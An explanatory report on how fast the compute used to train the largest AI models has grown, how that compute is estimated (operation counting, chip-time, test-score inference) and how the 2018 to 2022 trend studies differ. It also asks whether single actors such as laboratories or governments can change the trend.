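# How fast the compute used to train the largest AI models grows, and whether single actors can change it

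## Training compute, doubling times and the question about single actors

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce one AI model. For the largest models, it has doubled every few months since about 2010, compared with nearly every two years in the decades before. Most published estimates of the pace since 2010 range from one doubling every 3.4 months to about one a year, though Alex Lyzhov (2021) found a doubling time of more than two years for the period from 2018 to 2020. Forecasts based on the trend depend heavily on which figure is used. Who controls the growth is also disputed. One argument is that so many companies, investors and researchers contribute to it that any one of them could drop out and barely change it.

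### What a training run is

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. To train a language model, a computer feeds text into the function, which predicts what comes next. The computer then compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually begin with pretraining, the broad stage on large datasets, and then refine the model's behaviour in post-training. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and the final training run produces the model that the developer names and releases.

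Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications, so researchers measure it by counting floating-point operations, or FLOP. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines compute as all the arithmetic performed over the entire run. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures a chip's speed.

Older work often uses a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which made the trend widely known, defined it as 10^15 operations per second for one day, which is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, or about 10^20. OpenAI likened the unit to the kilowatt-hour. It counted each addition and multiplication separately, and it tried to count the operations the chips actually performed, a number well below what they could have performed at peak speed.

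Training AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's count, or 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI is a non-profit institute that keeps databases on AI models and chips. The largest training run listed in its key findings is that of Grok 4, a language model from the laboratory xAI, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or close to six million petaflop/s-days. That is about a billion times the compute used for AlexNet.

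### One run and the compute stock

A final training run takes up a small part of a developer's computing. Before it starts, the company runs experiments at smaller scales, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with total spending on research computing at three companies. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The last two are much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings made the estimates possible. These figures are highly uncertain. Excluding MiniMax's video models, whose compute is especially uncertain, lowers its share to about 12%. The percentages also measure spending rather than computing operations. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of operations, because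 experiments leave chips idle more often.

Developers also need computing to run finished models for their users, which is called inference. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing included about $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with at most 27% going to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

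A company's compute stock is all the computing power it can use for these purposes. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. This compares specifications, and real performance can differ. Using the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. Companies worldwide had bought roughly 20 million by then, though perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running.

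A training run can use far less compute than a developer's stock of chips could supply. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. By a rough calculation, 1.7 million H100s working at a third of that speed would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations a day, enough to complete all of Grok 4's training in ten days. No developer would use all its chips for one run, so the size of a run depends on how the developer allocates its chips as well as on how many exist.

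The two quantities also grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the compute used in the largest language-model runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year and the world's stock threefold, the largest run's share of the world's computing power would rise tenfold every four and a half years. That cannot go on indefinitely, so a trend in one of these quantities is poor evidence about the other.

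### Why forecasters count compute

Researchers track training compute partly because they can measure it. OpenAI named three drivers of AI progress in its analysis: better algorithms, more data and more compute. It found compute by far the easiest to measure. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) chose compute for the same reason in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. An outsider can often work out a model's compute from a published description, or from the number of chips and days used to train it, while nobody has a comparable unit for measuring good ideas.

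Ease of counting would be a weak reason if the number had little to do with what models can do, but more compute has gone with better performance, and in a regular way. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) tracked the loss of language models, a measure of how badly they predict text, as compute, model size and data increased. The loss followed power laws, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, that is, seven factors of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the relation as

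L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to data. The exponent α is usually small. With α = 0.05, to take a round number for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. Steady improvement then requires multiplying compute again and again, which is one reason the trend is exponential at all. The same text warns that the slope differs from one experimental setting to another and that the law describes a range of observations, with no guarantee beyond it.

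Loss also doesn't directly measure how useful a model is. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked instead at scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, they attribute 80–90% of the differences in performance to training compute. Across all 809 models the share is only 32%, with the rest attributed to shared technical progress, company-specific methods, and peculiarities of single models. The frontier figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from comparing just two models, the top scorer in an early period and the top scorer in a late one. Still, compute at the top of their sample grew by a factor of about 5,000, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5, so it would take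 a large error for algorithmic progress to have mattered more than compute.

### Doubling times and yearly growth

Studies report the pace of growth either as a doubling time or as a yearly factor, and comparing them requires a conversion. Suppose that compute multiplies by g each year. Starting from C₀, it reaches

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

after t years. It has doubled when g^t = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln g = ln 2, so t = ln 2 / ln g years, and in months

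doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

For g = 5, the doubling time is 8.32 / 1.61, or 5.2 months. Conversely, a doubling time of d months means a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/d). Some studies give the slope in orders of magnitude per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of g.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
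| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | about 205,000× | Largest runs, 2012 to 2018 |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | about 3,000× | Frontier language models since 2020 |
| 5.7 months | 4.3× | 0.63 | about 1,500× | Regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 |
| 9.9 months | 2.3× | 0.36 | about 67× | Large-scale models, 2015 to 2022 |
| 21.3 months | 1.5× | 0.17 | about 7× | Models before 2010 |

The 3.4-month figure is from OpenAI, the 5.2-month figure is from Epoch AI's dashboard, and the other three are from Sevilla and colleagues. OpenAI's numbers can be used to check the formula. The company reported that training compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. A factor of 300,000 is 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each. That is about the interval between the two systems.

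Over five years, training compute grows 205,000 times if it doubles every 3.4 months, and about 1,500 times if it doubles every 5.7 months. Two forecasts that start from the same model but use these different doubling times will therefore differ by a factor of about 140 after five years, and the ratio between them doubles every 8.4 months. Even the difference between doubling times of 5.2 and 5.7 months produces a factor of two over five years. Small differences in how researchers select models or fit the trend line therefore lead to large differences in their forecasts.

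### The question about single actors

Whether a single actor can change the trend depends on how different the path of training compute would be if that actor behaved differently and everyone else were free to adjust. Adjustment matters because it can offset the actor's change. If a laboratory cancels an order for chips and a rival buys them, the laboratory's own computing shrinks but the world's total hardly changes. Replacement is the extent to which others do what an actor leaves undone, and much of the disagreement is about its size.

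A path can differ in two ways. Statisticians who study the effect of an event on a series of measurements fit a line before the event and a line after it, and they separate a jump between the lines from a change in steepness. *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, a methodological paper on such studies, *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, sets out the standard model. Applied to the logarithm of compute, and leaving out the error term, it reads

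log C(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D

where T is the time of the event and D is 0 before it and 1 after. The coefficient β₂ is a level shift: the trend moves up or down once and continues at its old rate, so that every later model arrives earlier or later than it would have. The coefficient β₃ is a slope change, a lasting difference in the growth rate itself.

A one-time shift in the level of training compute and a change in its growth rate may look alike over a few years, but they have very different consequences. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, an actor who halves it once leaves it at half of what it would have been, both five and ten years later. An actor who lowers the growth rate to fourfold a year leaves it at about a third of what it would have been after five years and about a ninth after ten. A temporary slowdown has the same long-run effect as a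 level shift. One year of fourfold growth, followed by a return to fivefold, leaves compute permanently 20% below the original trend.

Such effects would be hard to see in the data. OpenAI aimed to estimate the compute of a single model to within a factor of two to three. If growth slowed from five to four times a year, compute would take about three years to fall a factor of two below the earlier trend. An actor could therefore change the growth rate for some time before the change was visible in a chart, and an apparent bend in a chart may not be caused by any actor.

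The answer also depends on whether one measures the largest single run or the world total. A single developer can set a new record for the largest run by its own decision. At the end of 2025 xAI, now part of SpaceX, probably had the smallest computing stock of the five big American laboratories that Epoch AI tracks, about 615,000 H100-equivalents, yet its Grok 4 is the largest run Epoch AI has on record. Rivals disclose little, so a larger one may exist. The world total is too spread out for one laboratory to determine it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the top five laboratories together used less than half.

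"Actor" is just as broad a term. A researcher controls some working hours and perhaps an idea that others will copy. A laboratory decides how much to spend and how much of its hardware to use for one run. A chip maker supplies many laboratories at once, and a government can subsidise or forbid sales to all the laboratories in a country. We could therefore infer little about export controls from evidence that one researcher's resignation changes nothing, or about the researcher's influence from a successful export control.

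Evidence on the pace of growth comes from databases of published models, the trend lines researchers fit to them, and company disclosures about chips and spending. Evidence on single actors is less direct, because nobody can observe how compute would have grown without OpenAI or Nvidia. It consists of economic reasoning about whether others would have done the same work in an actor's absence, cases in which one company moved first or a government restricted supply, and what developers and their critics say about the developers' influence.

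## How the compute of one model is estimated

Developers often don't publish the number of operations in a training run, so outsiders must estimate it. Most use one of two methods that OpenAI set out in 2018. Operation counting uses the model's design and the amount of training data, while the chip-time method uses the hardware and how long it ran. Software profilers can in principle count operations as a program runs, but *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Epoch AI's guide to both methods, reports that none of the profilers tested handled training well enough to use.

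### Counting operations

Training a network on one example takes two passes. In the forward pass, the network turns the input into a prediction. In the backward pass, the computer goes through the layers in reverse and works out how the error would change if each parameter changed. Operation counting starts with the cost of one forward pass and scales it up:

training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × examples × epochs

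An epoch is one trip through the whole dataset. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and a backward pass that takes about twice as much compute. At each layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, to adjust them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass through that layer. The first layer can skip the calculation for its inputs because no layer precedes it, so 3 is slightly too high.

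AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs. One forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, each of which is a multiplication followed by an addition and counts as two operations. The total is

1.2 × 10^6 images × 90 epochs × 0.75 × 10^9 multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP.

OpenAI gives the result as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, although the rounded inputs in its appendix come to 0.0056. A larger error, a factor of two, can arise from overlooking that some papers and profilers count a multiply-add as one operation instead of two.

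### Six operations per parameter per token

For language models there is a shortcut that needs only two numbers. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the computer uses each parameter once per token, multiplying it by some number and adding the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass costs twice as much and adds four, so

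C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used this reasoning for GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that their paper introduced. It has 174.6 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 174.6 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP,

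or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The calculation ignores attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. Brown and colleagues put attention at typically under 10% of the total for the models they analysed. Its cost per token grows with the length of the text, so leaving it out matters more for models trained on very long documents.

The shortcut also assumes that a model uses every parameter on every token, which not all models do. Google's T5 uses one half of its parameters to process the input and the other half to generate the output, so each token passes through only one half. Brown and colleagues therefore counted three operations per parameter per token for T5 instead of six.

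Mixture-of-experts models need a much larger correction. In these models, parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. N should therefore count only the active parameters, those used for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this to Trinity Large, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. With 17 trillion training tokens, the compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 31 times too high.

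Parameter counts are a poor guide to compute across different designs. Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model from 2020, has 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3. Yet training it took about a quarter as many operations as training GPT-3, according to figures in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021).

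The factor of six also applies only to training on existing text. In reinforcement learning the model first generates the text, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses eight or ten operations per parameter for each generated token, depending on the set-up.

### Multiplying chips by time

The chip-time method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilization

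AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second. OpenAI took the midpoint of 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, and assumed a utilization of 33%:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

OpenAI gives this as 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, 7% above its count of operations. The two methods usually differ by more. For Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, OpenAI got 0.30 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 0.25 from chip time. For Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 candidate networks, it got 22 by counting operations and 31 from chip time. When Epoch AI compared the methods on several models, the largest gap was a factor of 1.7.

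Most of the uncertainty in a chip-time estimate usually comes from utilization. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because developers can't always divide the work evenly among them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the rules for its model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Some runs fall outside that range. GPT-3 ran on V100 chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second, and OpenAI measured an actual speed of 24.6 trillion, which is a utilization of about 20%. Patterson and colleagues list 10,000 of these chips and 14.8 days of training:

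10,000 × 24.6 × 10^12 × 14.8 × 86,400 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

An outsider who knew the chips and the days but assumed 33% utilization would have got 5.3 × 10^23, about 1.7 times too much.

The near-perfect match with the operation count for GPT-3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Patterson and colleagues may have calculated the training time of 14.8 days from the other figures. They say that OpenAI supplied the total operations and the measured speed, but not that it supplied the training time. T5 is a better test. Brown and colleagues counted 3.3 × 10^22 operations for its largest version, and Patterson and colleagues, who had Google's own measurements, arrived at 4.05 × 10^22. The two teams worked at different companies, and their figures differ by about 20%.

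Peak speed can also mislead because it depends on the numerical format. Chips perform more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits. The MedBERT paper reports training a medical language model for a week on one V100 but doesn't name the format, which Epoch AI notes could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. For such reasons, Epoch AI counts operations whenever it has enough information.

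### When the developer discloses nothing

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4.5 in early 2025 without disclosing its parameter count, dataset or hardware. Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute from the data centre where it believed the training took place, a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It used satellite images and an outside estimate to judge the size of the cluster, and thought that training probably ran from May to September. It estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, with each range spanning the 10th to 90th percentiles.

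These ranges can also give an estimate in FLOP under two further assumptions: a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second (the H100's rating in 16-bit format) and utilization within Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50%.

| | Low end | High end | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 1.8 |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
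| Training compute | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.6 |

The three quantities are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If they vary independently, each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and 30% and 50% are also 10th and 90th percentiles, then the middle 80% of outcomes runs from about 1.4 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of this range is still 3.4 times the bottom, which is about nine months of growth at the trend's fivefold a year.

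Even the wider range in the table may be too narrow. In a separate list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it seems to have inferred from the model's test scores. The smallest cluster and the shortest run in the table would give a total that low only if the chips averaged 21% of their peak speed.

Other evidence supports the higher figures. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, describing the project as an attempt at another tenfold jump. If he meant raw compute, Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 implies 2.1 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, which is well inside the chip-time range. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also says that GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4. But Tootoonchian also said that no single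 cluster had enough computing power, so OpenAI had to train across several. That makes any chip count based on one site less reliable, and the real number could be higher.

When a developer reveals neither a model's design nor its training hardware, researchers usually infer the compute from test scores. For each of many standard tests, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of other models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median across tests. To check the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute the same way. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

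Sometimes the best evidence of a model's training compute is a remark about its training cost. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI estimated that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

### How much the errors matter

OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two to three for models from 2012 onwards, and only for the right order of magnitude for older systems. Sevilla and colleagues compared methods where they could, and on that basis expected most of their 2022 estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two. Epoch AI now labels each estimate by its quality. The 90% confidence interval is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Estimates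 for recent closed models are therefore often less certain than those for models from a decade ago.

For the growth rate, this matters less than one might expect. If every estimate were twice the true value, the whole trend line would move up and its slope would stay the same. Random errors mostly cancel out, and their remaining effect on a straight-line fit has a simple formula:

uncertainty of the slope = σ / (S × √n)

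Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors in the logarithm of compute, S is the standard deviation of the release dates, and n is the number of models. Suppose each estimate is wrong by a random factor between ½ and 2, with every factor in that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. In orders of magnitude, σ is then 0.17. With 72 models spread evenly over 12 years, S is about 3.5 years, and the slope is uncertain by

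0.17 / (3.5 × 8.5) ≈ 0.006 orders of magnitude per year.

A doubling time of 5.7 months corresponds to a slope of 0.63, so the error is about 1%, or less than two days in the doubling time. At that pace, compute grows by more than seven orders of magnitude over the 12 years, so a factor of two in either direction is comparatively small. The same errors have a larger effect on short series with few models. With 16 models spread over six and a half years, they shift a doubling time of 9.9 months by about 0.6 months. To account for these errors, Sevilla and colleagues repeatedly resampled the models and multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 before refitting the line.

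An error that changes steadily over time doesn't cancel out, however many models are included. If utilization rose from 20% to 40% over six years while researchers using the chip-time method assumed 33% throughout, they would overestimate the compute of early models and underestimate that of late ones. Their estimate of total growth over the period would be half the true figure. If they measured fivefold growth a year, the true rate would be 5.6-fold, and the doubling time would be 4.8 months instead of 5.2. Epoch AI found weak evidence that utilization has risen, but left this out of its main analysis of frontier models because the data were poor and the effect was small.

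Estimates from test scores can bias the trend in the opposite direction. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given score, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting its curves only to relatively efficient models. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because Google released that model later than the others Epoch AI had estimated with the method. The bias matters especially for trend lines whose latest points come from closed models, since points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope.

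### What a final-run figure leaves out

The databases exclude failed attempts and the smaller experiments that developers use to choose a design, so even an accurate estimate of the final run misses much of the computing behind a model. Epoch AI recommends leaving these out, partly because someone reproducing the model would not need to repeat them and developers seldom report them. When a developer builds on an existing model, Epoch AI does include the compute used to pretrain that model.

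Developers rarely repeat a full-scale run. For example, Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, but decided that retraining would cost too much. Most of the hidden compute therefore comes from smaller runs, and there is no standard multiplier for estimating it from the final run. Patterson and colleagues mention an automated model design project in which exploration used about as much compute as the final run. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI imply a ratio of about nine to one.

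Outsiders who try to include the compute used for experiments can make large errors. Google researchers used an automated search to find a better design for a language network, and tested the candidate designs on a small task to save time and money. Strubell and colleagues assumed that the search had run at full size when they estimated its energy use. Patterson and colleagues found that this estimate was 18.7 times too high for an organisation with average equipment.

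Generated training data is harder to classify. If a developer uses a large model to write text and then trains a smaller model on it, the usual figure for the smaller model omits the compute used to produce the text. Epoch AI leaves open whether the compute used to train the large model should also count towards the small one. If developers rely more on generated data each year, final-run figures will increasingly understate the compute their models require, and measured growth will be slower than actual growth.

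Training at lower numerical precision can raise a model's compute estimate. OpenAI ignored the number format when it counted operations, and Epoch AI does not adjust for it either. Denain and Wu use a peak speed for the Nvidia H800 chip of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit format and 1.513 × 10^15 in 8-bit format. At equal utilization, a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can report about 50% more FLOP from the same chips in the same time, although each operation is less precise. Part of the growth in training compute since 2010 may therefore come from developers moving to less precise operations.

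## Trend lines fitted between 2018 and 2022

The first studies of the growth of training compute reached very different conclusions. OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months. Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had almost stopped, and in 2022 Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months. Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' start and end dates and from a few game-playing systems.

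To estimate a doubling time from a list of models, researchers plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date. They then fit a straight line by least squares, choosing the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Because the distances are squared, a single model far from the others shifts the line a lot, especially if it was published near the beginning or end of the period.

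### Fifteen systems and a doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. Its chart shows fifteen of them, from 2012 to the end of 2017. In most cases, OpenAI confirmed the details with the original researchers. The post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quoted the next day. OpenAI later corrected it to 3.4 months.

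The 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero fits this figure, but it involves only two of the fifteen systems. OpenAI's worked examples and the 300,000-fold ratio give the compute of twelve, and a line fitted to those twelve has a doubling time of 3.3 months. One of them is DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. By OpenAI's count, it used 2.7 × 10^−5 petaflop/s-days, 200 times less than AlexNet had used a year earlier, so it was hardly a large run for its time. Without DQN, the doubling time rises to 3.7 months, which changes a five-year extrapolation by a factor of about 3.5.

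OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon. But it also wrote that no one could tell from past trends how long the growth would last.

In 2019, OpenAI extended the series back to the perceptron, an early neural network that it dates to 1959. The ten older papers it added gave a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. This roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Order-of-magnitude estimates are accurate enough to fit this trend, because compute that doubles every two years grows by almost eight orders of magnitude between 1959 and 2012.

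Errors of that size cast more doubt on another of OpenAI's conclusions, that the booms and busts in AI investment had little effect on compute. When compute doubles every two years, it takes nearly seven years to grow tenfold. A pause of several years could therefore easily go unnoticed in ten data points that may each be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Whether growth stopped after 2017

Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) added seven later models to OpenAI's chart. The compute used in the largest runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary of the comparison, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. To get back to OpenAI's trend line, a developer would have needed a run about 100 times the size of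 GPT-3's, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

Starting from AlphaGo Zero makes the stall look worse. In the twelve-system refit, AlphaGo Zero used about ten times as much compute as the line predicts for its date. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero's level, the largest run in April 2021 would have used more than 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. Lyzhov's factor of 100 is much smaller largely because it measures the distance to OpenAI's line, which passes well below AlphaGo Zero. Still, GPT-3 was far below OpenAI's line, so growth had clearly slowed.

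How much growth had slowed depended on uncertain estimates of a few systems. One was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. An earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would have kept the trend roughly on course, but it assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days each. Lyzhov believed that most of the 600 were versions trained one after another, and instead counted 12 agents over 44 days, which gave 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. A commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had used the speed of a whole circuit board for each chip, and corrected the figure to 6 × 10^22. The highest of these estimates was 40 times the lowest. Epoch AI now lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

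Another commenter suggested that the slowdown might be temporary and due to disruptions in supply and demand. Larger runs followed within months. In October 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia presented Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that took 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, almost three times as much as GPT-3.

### The 2022 dataset and its three eras

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022, about three times as many as any earlier study. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or deployment in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onwards had had little time to gather citations, so the researchers used their own judgement for those.

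They next removed systems with unusually low compute, using a Z-score:

Z = (log C − m) / s

Here C is the system's compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log C among systems published within a year and a half of that system. Five of the 123 systems had a Z-score below −2 and were dropped. Many of these came from fairly new fields, such as AI for playing poker or the card game Hanabi.

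They used the same score to identify large-scale models, which seemed to follow a separate trend line from late 2015. Large-scale models have a Z-score of at least 0.76. All other systems that passed the lower cut-off are regular-scale models.

The table below gives the results for each era. Its intervals contain the middle 95% of the doubling times from 1,000 rounds of resampling and refitting (a bootstrap).

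| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The intervals are approximate. Another table in the paper, which also covers 72 regular-scale models but starts in 2012, gives the same 5.7 months with an interval of only 4.9 to 6.7. The bootstrap also allows for errors of only up to a factor of two, which may be too small, since Epoch AI now allows a factor of three even for its most reliable estimates.

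The acceleration around 2010 is the best-supported result, because the intervals for the growth rates before and after it are far apart. Its exact date is less clear. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump in the data, and their results barely change if the second era starts in 2012, the year of AlexNet. They preferred 2010 because by then researchers were training large networks on graphics chips and getting competitive results from deep networks.

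The pace was similar across most types of AI. Compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems. The study found no consistent trend for games. Its best estimate was a doubling every 4.5 months, but the 13 systems were so scattered that compute fell over time in some of the bootstrap samples. The lack of a consistent trend in games matters for the earlier work because several of the largest systems in OpenAI's chart played games.

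### Why 3.4 months became 5.7

Sevilla and colleagues tested their disagreement with OpenAI by refitting their data over the period OpenAI used, from AlexNet (September 2012) to AlphaZero (December 2017), a successor to AlphaGo Zero. Doubling times are in months, with 95% intervals in brackets. The large-scale series begins in September 2015.

| Models | To December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
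|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) |
| Large-scale | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) |

Over the same period, a trend line fitted to 31 systems chosen by different rules gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The larger sample therefore explains little of the gap. The remaining differences are that OpenAI's data ended in 2017 and that OpenAI fitted one line to regular-scale and large-scale models together. Mixing them steepens the line because all seven large-scale models date from the last 27 months of the period, which raises the line's later end.

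According to the paper, either difference is enough to explain the gap. The difference in period has the larger effect. Extending the data to 2022 while keeping all the models lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 5.7 months. Removing the large-scale models while keeping OpenAI's dates lengthens it to 4.5 months.

Chance could account for much of the rest. The interval around 3.7 months runs from 2.8 to 6.2, which includes 5.7. OpenAI published no interval for its 3.4 months, but it had half as many systems, so its estimate was probably at least as uncertain. Five years of data were not enough to measure the doubling time precisely.

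### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues interpret these results in two ways. In one, all models follow a single trend, with training compute doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. In the other, large-scale models split off from the main trend in late 2015, while regular-scale models stayed on it.

Sevilla and colleagues favour treating the largest models as a separate trend, for two reasons. First, this fits the years after 2017 better than the single trend, which Lyzhov had shown failed in that period. Second, companies had begun to spend far more on a few projects than earlier trends suggested. Rough outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar at $12 million and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. Sevilla and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily tell whether such projects were a separate category or the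 top end of the old one. If the estimates are roughly right, costs fell from each project to the next, which looks more like an early burst of spending than the start of a new upward trend.

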